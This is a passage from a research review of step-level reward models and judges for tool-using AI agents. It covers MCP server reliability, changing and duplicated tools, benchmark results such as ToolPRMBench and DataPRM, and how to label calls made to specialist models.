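| GPT-5 | 99.2 / 3.9 | 99.2 / 5.1 | 99.0 / 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 / 5.4 | 99.0 / 18.9 | 98.9 / 17.6 |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4 / 65.6 | 97.8 / 67.8 | 97.8 / 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 / 89.1 | 60.6 / 75.6 | 56.3 / 69.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 / 86.4 | 55.3 / 86.2 | 49.8 / 67.2 |

The newer models scored nearly the same in all three conditions because they can solve the problems without tools, so their scores are weak evidence that they can cope with a bad list of tools. The older models lost more when the intended tools were removed, although their figures need some caution. In three cases, the published overall accuracy is higher than both the accuracy with tool calls and the accuracy without them, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same problems. Llama 3 8B, the weakest model,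 called a tool in 93% of the problems that offered only distractors, and got fewer than 9% of those right. On a harder set of 329 problems with tools written by people, removing the intended tools made a much larger difference.

Choi and colleagues also had people mark every type of error in a sample of failed attempts. When the list of tools contained distractors or lacked the intended ones, wrong tool choices occurred alongside a wider range of other errors. This could mean one bad choice leads to several bad steps, but the researchers caution that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

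The label for a tool call depends on which other tools were available. Suppose the Madrid agent has no tool for past weather, only one for forecasts. A forecast call for July 2023 is a mistake, even if the forecast tool is the closest match on the list. A web search for the temperature is now a good step, though it would be a poor one if the agent had a tool for past weather. If nothing on the list can supply the temperature, the best step is to tell the user so. A dataset that records the agent's calls but not the list of available tools doesn't contain enough information to label those calls.

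### Tools that don't work

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how many published servers start. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 less than six weeks earlier. Afsar drew 400 at random from those that run on the user's computer and come from npm, a large public library of software packages. A program tried to start each one once, without a password or other credentials.

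| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and responded | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

If an agent picked three of these servers at random, all three would start only about 12% of the time. Agents don't pick at random, and popular servers are probably more reliable. In a hand-picked group of 24 well-known servers, 16 (66.7%) started, but the group is so small that the 18-point gap from 48.8% could be chance. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been temporary, and 48.8% is a minimum. The sample also left out remotely hosted servers, which make up about half of the registry.

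Those remote servers fail too. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the ToolGate group) tested remote MCP servers from 1,869 projects every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Afsar also cites a security audit in which 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later.

Agents rarely meet such failures in benchmarks. MCP-Atlas uses real servers, but Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each one and restart it between runs. In April 2026, Scale AI also began to retry calls automatically after temporary errors. The retries make the comparison between models fairer, since no model loses marks because a server was briefly down, but they make the benchmark a weaker test of how agents handle temporary errors. The scores in the paper match those on the updated leaderboard, so apparently, even with the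 retries, agents didn't recover from an error in 10.3% of failures.

It isn't always clear whether a call to a dead server is a mistake. The first such call would score 0 under AgentProcessBench's rule for missing web pages, because the agent couldn't have known the server was dead. The second call is harder to score. The benchmark penalises unchanged repeats, but Scale AI's software now repeats a call unchanged after a temporary error, and Nath and colleagues did the same when a service was overloaded. If the error message gives a one-minute wait before retrying, the agent should wait and repeat the call. If the server no longer exists, the agent should try another tool. If the message is vague, one retry is sensible but ten are too many, so any rule has to set a limit somewhere in between.

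Unreliable tools also distort labels from repeated continuation, which estimate a step's value by restarting the agent from that step many times. Suppose the weather server goes down for an hour, and a researcher runs all the continuations from step 4 of the Madrid trajectory during that hour. Every one fails, so the correct call for 12 July appears worthless. Running more continuations during the outage wouldn't help. The researcher would have to spread them over several days or replay recorded server replies.

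A server that starts normally can still mislead the agent. Afsar found no serious formatting errors in the definitions of the 2,766 tools on the 195 working servers. But a valid definition can omit what the agent needs to know. In *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, a developer's blog post, Li (2026) graded servers with a program that checks how well they document their tools. Eleven of the 36 got a D or an F, and nearly all of those had parameters with no description. The grades reflect Li's own criteria, and the program didn't test whether agents fail with these servers.

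Missing descriptions make it hard to assign blame. Suppose the agent needs the temperature in Madrid on 12 July, and the weather tool has a "date" parameter with no stated format. The agent writes 12/07/2023, but the tool reads it as 7 December and returns the wrong temperature without an error message. A judge that looks only at the date would accept the call, while one that notices the temperature is implausibly cold for July might reject it. The agent made a reasonable choice with the information it had, so it deserves little blame. It would be more at fault if it then used the temperature without questioning it.

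### Tools that change

Liu and colleagues also traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. To test how such changes affect agents, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds. Each round made one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewording a description. They told the model to keep the original functions working.

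Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions after three and five rounds. Another model rated, from 1 to 10, how well they completed each task.

| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
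| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 |

The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about 14%, while those of two of the weaker models hardly changed. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 on average and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81, but removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. For the three leading models, errors in planning and in interpreting tool replies each rose by about a third, while wrong tool choices and format errors did not become much more common.

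Liu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to adapt to changing tools, because agents in their main test did worse with newer versions. The drop may instead come from how the tasks were chosen. The researchers generated them from the original tools and kept only those that scored well for solvability, so almost any change could make the tools fit the tasks less well. Each attempt also began with the current tool descriptions and no memory of earlier versions, so the agent had nothing to unlearn. A smaller test with real version histories supports this explanation, since agents there did worse with the older tools. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with older versions of them.

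One of the paper's examples shows how changing a tool's description can affect step labels. A user wants to know which morning trains run from Beijing to Shanghai. At first, the ticket tool accepts a station's name or code, and the agent gets all the trains between the two cities with a direct call. The new description recommends looking up the station codes with another tool. The agent does this but then searches for trains between only one pair of stations, and its score drops from perfect to 5. The lookup would have been redundant under the old description, but under the new one it follows the documentation and looks like a good step, even though it led to a worse answer.

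The next table shows the Madrid task with some invented changes. The original label is +1 for the calls that request the temperature in Madrid and Oslo on 12 July.

| Change to the weather tool | Do the old calls still run? | Is +1 still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer description | Yes | Yes |
| New optional parameter for humidity | Yes | Yes |
| A new tool that compares two cities | Yes | Debatable, because one call would now be enough |
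| Default unit changes to Fahrenheit | Yes | No, because the difference comes out as 23.4 instead of 13 |
| Tool withdrawn | No | No |

The change of unit is the most troublesome because the same calls run without an error, and a program that compares them with the old reference would still mark them correct. A researcher who stored the tool's definition with each label could at least find the labels that need rechecking.

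Many trajectories could include at least one tool that has changed. If 45.4% of tools stay unchanged and tools change independently, only about 4% of trajectories that use four different tools would have all four unchanged. That estimate is pessimistic, because tools on the same server tend to change together and many changes don't affect whether a call is correct.

Developers can also divide the same functions among tools in different ways. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, built simulated devices and services whose functions the agent could reach through one, two, four or eight to ten tools. In their smart-home example, the agent has to lock the doors, turn on the cameras and set an alarm rule for the night. The reference solution takes eight calls with the most specialised tools, three with four broader tools, and five with one or two tools. The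 nine small models they tested did best with four tools.

The researchers wrote a separate reference solution for each arrangement, because a label for the fifth call in an eight-call solution doesn't match any call in a three-call solution. The number of tools would also affect any training method that adds up the scores of correct steps, since the agent would get eight points with one set of tools and three with another for the same work. A checklist of results, such as whether the doors are locked, would remain valid for all four arrangements.

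### Repeated tools

A benchmark may contain fewer different tools than its size suggests. Afsar compared the names and descriptions of tools on working MCP servers with those in two benchmarks, BFCL and UltraTool. In BFCL, 6,002 of 8,726 tool records (68.8%) were exact repeats, compared with 85.6% in UltraTool and 0.4% among the MCP tools.

The figure for BFCL isn't necessarily a flaw, because a benchmark that uses one weather tool in 50 tasks will list it 50 times. Afsar notes that the percentage depends heavily on which files one counts, and this count leaves out the tools for BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which are in separate files. After Afsar removed the exact repeats, 16.7% of BFCL's tools still had a near-duplicate in the benchmark, compared with 2.8% of real tools and 0.3% of UltraTool's. So an artificial set of tools can be more varied than the real ones.

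Repeated tools do matter when researchers use these records to train and test a step judge. If they split the raw records at random, many tools in the test set will also be in the training data, so the judge could score well by remembering how to use particular tools. Removing the repeats before the split would prevent this and reduce BFCL from 8,726 tools to 2,724.

Afsar found no near-duplicates between real servers by different developers, while Tang and colleagues found that almost every tool has an alternative. These results are compatible because Afsar compared wording and Tang and colleagues compared function, and two developers can describe the same operation in different words. Afsar also can't rule out that some developers copied other people's code and rewrote the descriptions.

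The alternatives are the bigger problem for step labels. If the agent has several of the 18 Gmail tools and the reference solution names only one, a program that compares calls with the reference would mark a good call to another tool as wrong. Bandi and colleagues avoid this in MCP-Atlas by scoring only the final answer, so an agent can use any sequence of calls that leads to the right facts.

### Actions with lasting effects

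Scoring only the final answer can miss mistakes an agent makes along the way. MCP-Atlas includes servers for files, Slack messages and code repositories, where an agent can change things. An agent that deleted a file by mistake would still pass if it reached the right answer, because the scoring covers only the facts it reports. This problem hardly arises in ToolComp, because searching, looking up prices and calculating don't change anything.

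If a weather request times out, the agent can send it again. If a payment times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Paying again is correct if the first payment failed and harmful if it succeeded, and the trajectory may contain no evidence either way. The best step is to check the account first. A labeller who sees only the trajectory could still mark an immediate second payment as −1 for taking an unnecessary risk, but would be judging the risk rather than the result.

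Tools that do the same thing make repeated actions harder to detect. Suppose an agent tries to send an email with "gmail_send", gets a time-out and then uses "send_via_gmail". The two calls differ, so a rule against exact repeats doesn't apply, but the recipient gets the email twice if the first call also sent it.

A judge can treat these cases differently only if it knows which tools change things. The standard has optional annotations for this, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's random draw had none. Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on all their tools and 122 had annotations on none. In the hand-picked group, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so studies of well-known servers probably understate the problem. An application that follows the standard's cautious defaults would treat more than half of the tools in the random draw as possibly destructive,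 even if many only look up information.

### Scores for results, not steps

The newer benchmarks create more realistic conditions than ToolComp, but they provide much less information about individual steps.

| Benchmark | Tools | Condition it adds | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | Plausible distractors on real servers | Facts in the final answer |
| ToolMATH | 12,369 | Similar or missing tools | Final answer |
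| MCPEvol-Bench | 1,272 | Changed tools | A model's ratings of the result and the planning |
| MCP-GRANITE | 1 to 10 at a time | The same functions divided differently | Task completion, and calls compared with a reference |

None of these benchmarks has human labels on the steps of an agent's own attempts, so they can't be used to measure how accurate a step judge would be under these conditions. However, MCP-Atlas includes a reference trajectory for each of its 500 public tasks, with the arguments of each call and the evidence it returned. Bandi and colleagues use these trajectories to check that the tasks are solvable and to diagnose failures. A researcher could also use them to label an agent's calls, but would need to allow for other valid sequences of calls.

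Labelling steps across the whole ecosystem would be a large but not impossible job. Ten labels for each of Tang and colleagues' 58,915 capabilities would come to about 589,000, roughly 69 times as many as in AgentProcessBench but fewer than the 800,000 in PRM800K. Keeping the labels correct would be harder, because someone would have to review a tool's labels each time its developer changed how it worked. The labels in PRM800K don't go out of date because they concern mathematics.

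## Does step supervision carry over to tools it was not trained on?

Ten labels for each capability would cover every kind of call in isolation, but the right label often depends on earlier calls. In the Madrid trajectory, the web search in step 2 is redundant because the stock tool has already supplied the date, but the same search would be a good step if the agent made it first. A complete set of labels would therefore have to cover at least every ordered pair of successive calls, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools.

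| Collection | Tools or capabilities | Ordered pairs | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolComp | 11 | 121 | 1,331 |
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | 48,400 | 10.6 million |
| Capabilities counted by Tang and colleagues | 58,915 | 3.5 billion | 204 trillion |

Nath and colleagues collected 1,731 step labels, about 14 on average for each pair of tools in ToolComp. Matching that density would take about 690,000 labels for MCP-Atlas and about 50 billion for the whole ecosystem. Most pairs would never occur in practice, but even if only one in a thousand did, the ecosystem would need 50 million labels, about 60 times as many as PRM800K has. A step judge for a large ecosystem therefore has to generalise to tools it was not trained on.

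### The ToolPRMBench test

Li and colleagues tested this with ToolPRMBench, where a judge sees the history and the tool descriptions, then chooses between a right action and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would score about 50%. The paper's text reports 984 pairs, but the counts for the benchmark's four parts add up to 987. The tasks come from four older benchmarks: BFCL, ToolSandbox, GTA and ToolTalk.

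The researchers collected the wrong actions in two ways. In offline sampling, a model follows a reference solution and proposes its own next action at each step. If the proposal differs from the reference in the tool or an important argument, the two actions form a pair. The proposal never runs, and the next step continues from the reference. In the Madrid task, a model might propose the weather call for 12 June, which would be paired with the reference call for 12 July.

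In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task and the researchers keep only the failures. A second model, which has the reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a better action. This method captures mistakes from real attempts, but the labels depend on the second model's diagnosis. Li and colleagues used it for BFCL and ToolSandbox.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku voted on the pairs. The researchers kept a pair if all three models rated the right action strictly better and dropped it if none did. People checked some of the split votes. In a random sample of 100 approved pairs, human judgement agreed with the label 96 times.

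Li and colleagues also trained three judges from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. They used 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox and none from GTA or ToolTalk. The "direct" judge learned from examples to name the better action. The "explaining" judge learned to write a short explanation before choosing, by imitating explanations from GPT-5-mini. They trained the third judge with reinforcement learning, sampling eight explanations and choices for each pair and giving a reward of 1 for each correct choice.

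The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge got right. The averages give the four benchmarks equal weight.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
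| Web-Shepherd | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Direct | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| Explaining | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Judges built for mathematics or web browsing did little better than guessing. Two other mathematical PRMs averaged 50.9% and 52.8%. Web-Shepherd, which had done well at choosing among five web actions, averaged 49.2% when choosing between two. It may have been at a disadvantage because the published evaluation prompt doesn't include the checklist it normally uses.

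Although these judges averaged near 50%, at least one did worse than chance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 29.7% of the 118 GTA pairs, too few to be bad luck. It must have picked actions by some feature that was more common in the wrong ones. An agent that used such a judge to choose its next call would probably do worse than one with no judge.

### How well did the trained judges generalise?

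Li and colleagues report that on two unfamiliar benchmarks, GTA and ToolTalk, the direct judge lost 20.4% and the explaining judge lost 13.6%, while the judge trained by reinforcement learning gained 21.8%. These figures match the relative changes from untrained Qwen3-4B, which averaged about 65% on the two benchmarks. The losses are therefore about 13 and 9 percentage points, and the gain is about 14.

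Most of the gain came from GTA, where the third judge got 100 of 118 pairs right and the untrained model got 75. On ToolTalk, the third judge got 63 of 86 right and the untrained model got 57, a difference that could be chance. The direct judge's loss came almost entirely from GTA, where its accuracy fell below 50%.

The way the pairs were made may explain that fall. In the training pairs, a model that had the reference solution wrote the right action, while the agent wrote the wrong one. On GTA, the right action came from the benchmark's reference solution. If the judge had learned to recognise the annotating model's style, that skill wouldn't help on GTA, and the judge might even prefer the wrong actions. The test changed both the tools and the way the pairs were made, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to unfamiliar tools.

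Reinforcement learning rewards only the choice, so the judge doesn't have to copy anyone's explanation. Li and colleagues think this makes the judge rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. *MATCH* describes a similar problem in agents, which generalise poorly to unseen tools when they are trained to imitate recorded tool use.

The judge trained by reinforcement learning has the highest average in the table, 78.6% against 75.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But that lead depends entirely on BFCL, which was in the judge's training data. Without BFCL, the judge averages 76.0%, while the three large prompted models average 84% to 85%. On ToolTalk, the judge is almost 20 points behind Claude. The seven-point gap on GTA amounts to only eight pairs and could be chance.

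GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had an advantage in this comparison because they helped to select the pairs, and a pair was more likely to be dropped if they disagreed with its label. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the specialised judge on both unfamiliar benchmarks, and it took no part in the selection, although a newer Gemini model did. So the selection probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Still, the specialised judge came close to much larger models on GTA with 4 billion parameters and 542 training pairs, which is a good result for a judge that costs far less to run.

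### Are the BFCL labels right?

All ten prompted models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored below 50% on BFCL. GPT-5's 44.1% on 111 pairs could be a chance deviation from 50%, but Qwen3-4B's 30.1% is too low for that, and all ten models are unlikely to have scored below 50% by chance. Something about these pairs makes the action labelled wrong look better to the models.

The result is even stranger because GPT-5 and Claude had voted on the labels. If GPT-5 had approved every pair and then judged consistently, it would have scored 100%. Perhaps many BFCL pairs had split votes. The wording of the vote may also have encouraged the models to agree, because they were asked whether the action labelled correct was strictly better. In the test, they had to choose without knowing the label.

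Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's disagreements with the BFCL labels. If GPT-5 were right every time it disagreed, about 56% of the BFCL labels would be wrong. BFCL makes up about 36% of the benchmark, so a random sample of 100 pairs would include about 20 of these errors. The human check found only four disagreements in total. It could have missed errors on that scale if its sample contained unusually few BFCL pairs or if seeing the labels influenced the checkers.

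An example from the paper suggests another explanation. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder. The agent can call *cp*, named after the standard command for copying files. The standard command accepts a path to a file in another folder, but BFCL's version works only in the current folder. The right action is therefore to change folders first, and the wrong one is to copy the files directly. A judge that relied on its knowledge of the standard command would choose the wrong action in every such case. If many BFCL pairs depend on rules like this, general models could score below 50% even if the labels are correct.

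Li and colleagues also used several judges to choose among eight attempts at GTA and BFCL tasks. Judges that scored higher on ToolPRMBench improved results more, while those that scored below 50% often made them worse. This is some evidence that the labels reflect BFCL's criteria for success. But 16 of the 17 judges scored between 30% and 58% on the BFCL pairs, so the one high scorer could account for much of the correlation on BFCL.

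The specialised judge's 86.4% on BFCL shows that it learned the benchmark's labels, but not necessarily that it judges tool calls better than GPT-5. Li and colleagues have since released the code and data, so a few people could relabel the 111 test pairs without seeing the existing labels, which would do much to settle whether it does.

### Hiding the names of tools

*ToolPRM* masks part of its training data by replacing names with random strings. A tool called "past_weather" with a parameter called "date" might become "xk4" with a parameter called "p7", leaving only the description to show that the tool returns the temperature on a past day. One advantage is that a judge can't mistake BFCL's *cp* for the standard command if it never sees the name. Making several masked copies of the data also increased the number of labels four to five times, to about 5.7 million, with almost no extra work.

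The method is promising for large ecosystems, where a judge will often encounter new names. However, the experiments don't show how much it helps. They include no PRM trained on the same data without masking, and the reported 99.38% accuracy was measured on test calls from the same two datasets as the training calls.

The tests on BFCL and ToolAlpaca are better evidence of generalisation, because the PRM was trained on other datasets. On ToolAlpaca, only the smallest agent improved much, and it improved more at choosing the right tool (77.4 to 82.7) than at filling in parameters (61.2 to 63.2). These gains also include the effect of searching among several drafts.

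Hiding names makes a judge rely entirely on the descriptions, which would be a problem with real MCP servers because many leave parameters undescribed. If "date" becomes "p7" and has no description, neither a person nor a model could tell what belongs there. A developer could keep the names when there is no description, but the judge would again be guessing from the name.

### From a search engine to Python

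Ma and colleagues report that their Tool-call Reward Model helps agents use unseen tools. They trained agents with a search engine, with and without scores for each search, then tested the agents on math problems they could solve by writing Python code. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of problems.

| Training method | Without call scores | With call scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 33.13% | 35.97% |
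| GRPO | 35.20% | 39.77% |

These gains of 2.8 and 4.6 points are larger than most of the gains from call scores on the tasks the agents were trained for. On MATH500, one of the three sets, both agents gained 3.8 points. Rewarding well-made searches apparently taught the agents something that also helps with writing code, perhaps to call a tool only when they need it. The results don't include an untrained agent, so it isn't clear whether search training with call scores improved the agents' mathematics overall or only harmed it less than search training without them.

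But this tests only the agent, since the judge scored only searches and never saw a Python call. In a system with many tools, agents could therefore benefit from step supervision on a few well-understood ones even if no judge can score the rest. That is useful for training, but it doesn't help an agent that needs an unfamiliar call checked before it runs.

Ma and colleagues tested the judge on a new dataset, though still with the search engine, and it worked about as well as on a familiar one. On HotpotQA, which supplied some of the judge's training questions, using it to choose among five attempts raised accuracy from 24.5% to 32.9%. Choosing perfectly would have given 37.5%, so the judge achieved 64% of the possible gain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the new dataset, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 17.7% out of a possible 20.3%, or 70% of the possible gain.

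For Python, Ma and colleagues trained a separate judge on 20,000 examples and wrote separate labelling instructions. The two sets of instructions differ on double-checking. A search for information the agent already has counts as unnecessary, so the web search in step 2 would score 0. But running a program to check a result the agent has worked out by hand can get full marks. Both rules are reasonable, since a calculation takes little compute and models make arithmetic errors. A judge that had learned only the rule for searches would mark useful Python checks as mistakes.

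The researchers also tried their method on tasks that require several tools, such as managing a library, maintaining employee records and planning travel. Call scores raised the result from 39.71 to 43.28 out of 100. The method therefore isn't limited to search and Python, but this experiment doesn't separate familiar tools from unfamiliar ones.

### Rewarding the search for tools

An agent with thousands of tools has to find the right one before calling it, and that search can have its own reward. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find and call tools from a set of more than 16,000 in ToolBench, a benchmark of web services. The agent describes the kind of tool it needs, and a program returns the tools with the most similar descriptions. The agent can search up to four times before choosing a set of tools and calling them.

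The reward for this stage includes a small part for correct formatting. The main part is

share of the needed tools that the agent finds × share of those that it keeps.

For the Madrid task, the agent needs the stock tool and the weather tool. This part of the reward is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if the agent finds both but keeps only the stock tool, and also 0.5 if it finds only the stock tool and keeps it. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. GRPO compares the two rewards separately, so a wrong answer doesn't count against a good search for tools.

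The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5 graded as completed when each system received the right tools and when it had to find them.

| System | Right tools supplied | Tools found by search |
|---|---|---|
| ToolOmni | 54.70 | 54.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.01 | 42.35 |
| ToolLLaMA v2 | 42.90 | 43.33 |

ToolOmni's average hardly changed when it had to find the tools, because a rise on the medium tasks offset a fall from 52.5% to 45.1% on the most difficult ones. It completed 52.2% of tasks with tools that were new to it and 56.0% of tasks from new categories, about as well as it did with familiar tools. GPT-3.5, an old general model, completed 50.6% and 42.1% of the same tasks.

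The separate reward for finding tools seems to explain little of this success. The full method scored 52.5%, and ordinary GRPO with a single reward scored 50.8%. With separate rewards but a combined update to the model, the score fell to 42.6%, so separating the rewards helped only when Huang and colleagues also updated the model for each stage in turn. The rule that the agent practised calls only after finding every needed tool mattered much more. Without it, the score was 38.5%.

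A program can compute the reward by comparing the agent's choice with a list of needed tools, so no step judge is required. Someone has to make that list, though, and like any reference solution, it may leave out equally good alternatives. Listing capabilities instead of individual tools would reduce this problem.

In training, a language model also simulated the tools' replies, so the agent had no practice with real outages or odd formats. Once the agent has chosen its tools, it can't search for others. For example, if its weather tool provides only forecasts, it can't go back for one that covers past weather.

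### A judge for data analysis

Qiu and colleagues instead built a judge for a single domain, data analysis. They trained DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run its own code, on more than 7,000 examples. They compared it with other ways of choosing among 4, 8 or 16 attempts at a task from DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions. The agent was a model with 235 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

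| How the attempt was chosen | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 29.56 | 26.89 | 24.00 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 32.66 | 33.11 | 34.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 33.11 | 35.33 | 36.89 |
| The agent's own model, prompted | 35.55 | 37.56 | 39.77 |
| DataPRM | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 |

All six existing PRMs that the researchers tried, most of them built for mathematics, did worse than a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose. More attempts should make it easier to find a correct one, but they also make it more likely that a poor PRM will give a wrong one a high score.

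Qiu and colleagues found that one cause was how the general PRMs scored correctable errors, such as a wrong guess at a column's name. The PRMs often gave these steps very low scores even when the final answer was correct, which penalises an agent for exploring an unfamiliar file.

DataPRM's lead over the better alternatives is small. On DABStep's 450 tasks, it solved 13 more than a majority vote and five more than the agent's own model acting as judge. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, it solved one more than either prompted judge. A version of DataPRM that couldn't run code and had no middle score reached 38.89% on DABStep, so running code and the middle score together added two percentage points.

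DataPRM's training examples came from scientific code on GitHub, so it carried over to new datasets and questions. But its agents always worked by writing and running code, so like Ma and colleagues' search judge, it succeeded on new tasks that used a familiar tool.

### One general judge or many specialised ones?

The next table compares the two approaches, using the strongest prompted general model in each accuracy test and the best specialised judge.

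| | Prompted general model | Specialised judge |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL pairs (in the specialised judge's training) | 47.2% | 86.4% |
| ToolTalk pairs (not in its training) | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Data analysis, best of 16 | 39.77% | 40.89% |
| Time per data-analysis check | 195 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Tokens per data-analysis check | 25,300 | 21,500 |
| Labelled data needed | None | 542 pairs to 20,000 examples |

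A specialised judge is more accurate than the strongest general models only on the tools or domain it was trained on, and even there the evidence is mixed. The BFCL result depends on labels that need checking, and the lead in data analysis is about one point. The strongest general models did better on unfamiliar tools. The general models tested in ToolPRMBench date from 2025, so newer ones may have a larger lead.

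The specialised judge, DataPRM, takes much less compute to run than the 235-billion-parameter model. It used almost as many tokens, but it has only 4 billion parameters, so each token takes far less compute to produce. Qiu and colleagues cut the average time from 25 seconds to 3.3 by running checks in parallel. That speed matters if a judge has to check every step while a user waits.

A general judge is easier to maintain than a set of specialised ones. If each specialised judge covered 100 of the ecosystem's 58,915 capabilities, about 590 judges would be needed. At 7,000 training examples each, they would require about 4 million examples, and developers would have to replace some of those examples whenever the tools changed. A general judge can instead read the tool's new description, provided that the tool's developer has updated it. But a general judge still needs some upkeep. DM-PRM,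 which uses a general commercial model as its judge, needed a different question for each environment.

Li and colleagues tried to produce training data more cheaply by having a model insert mistakes into correct solutions. When they retrained two judges on such data for GTA, each judge's accuracy rose by more than 22% in relative terms. On ToolTalk, one judge got slightly worse and the other hardly improved, so invented mistakes evidently don't always resemble the ones agents make.

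Using many judges also creates a problem when one task involves several domains. Suppose an agent finds figures through a search engine and analyses them in Python. A program has to decide which judge scores each step, and the scores may not mean the same thing. A score of 0.5 from DataPRM means a correctable error, while 0.5 from the Tool-call Reward Model means a call is as likely to be good as bad. Adding or multiplying these scores would favour one kind of tool for no good reason.

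Developers can avoid the choice by supervising only the result. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trains agents on MCP tools with a yes-or-no reward from an evaluator. The same framework improved agents for software engineering, research and general tool use, with only the task specification changed. The evaluator doesn't have to score individual calls, so it can be used with tools that are new to it. But the agent gets only one reward for the whole trajectory, which makes credit assignment difficult.

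The most practical choice may be to use trained judges for a few heavily used tools and a general model for everything else. Before relying on either kind of judge for a new group of tools, a developer could test it on about 100 pairs of actions labeled by people. The margin of error on its measured accuracy would be at most about ten points, which is small enough to tell a judge that is right 90% of the time from one that is guessing.

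## What changes when the tool is itself a model?

Most of the tools described so far look something up, do a calculation or run code. Nath and colleagues left open how step supervision could help an agent that hands work such as translation or image generation to specialist models. An early example of such an agent was HuggingGPT (2023), which used ChatGPT to dispatch tasks to models in the online repository Hugging Face. Newer systems such as MAESTRO, by Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), train a model specifically to dispatch tasks.

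### Judging the request and the reply

Suppose a museum asks an agent for a poster in Basque that advertises free entry for children under 12. The agent sends the English text to a translation model, then sends the translation to an image model and asks for a poster with a dinosaur on it.

A calculator always returns the same answer to the same sum, but the image model draws a different poster each time, and some may contain a misspelt word. Two very different designs could also both suit the museum, so a program can't grade the result by comparing it with a reference. At most, it could read the text in the image and check it against the translation.

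The translation itself is harder to check. If it lists free entry for children *over* 12, a step judge that is weak in Basque will probably miss the mistake. The error may also come from the agent. If the agent did not specify the target language, the translation model might reply in Spanish, and a judge that checked only the reply would wrongly attribute the error to the translation model.

The label for the agent's step should therefore depend mainly on the request. The table applies AgentProcessBench's three-way scale to the translation model call.

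| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Good request (names Basque and includes the full text) | +1 | 0, because the agent couldn't have known that the translation would be wrong |
| Bad request (doesn't name the language) | −1, because the translation model only happened to choose Basque | −1 |

The 0 label follows the benchmark's rule for a valid web address that leads to a missing page. The agent's use of the reply is a separate step with its own label. Putting Spanish text on the poster would deserve −1, because the agent could easily have noticed the wrong language, but passing on an error that only a Basque speaker would notice would not deserve −1.

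Labels based on the result alone are wrong when a good request gets a bad output or a bad request gets a good one. Suppose a clear request to the image model produces a usable poster 70% of the time and a vague request 40% of the time. If the agent writes both kinds equally often and each label depends on one poster, 35% of the labels will be wrong. As with repeated continuation, it takes many attempts to tell the two requests apart, about 20 posters from each in this example.

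### Training an agent to choose among models

Several groups have trained a small model, the orchestrator, to decide which other model to call and what to ask it. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives its orchestrator web search, a code interpreter, models for mathematics and programming, and general models such as GPT-5. Wu and colleagues' MAESTRO answers questions about images using five open models, including one for charts and one for medicine. *SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator to divide scientific questions among 16 commercial models.

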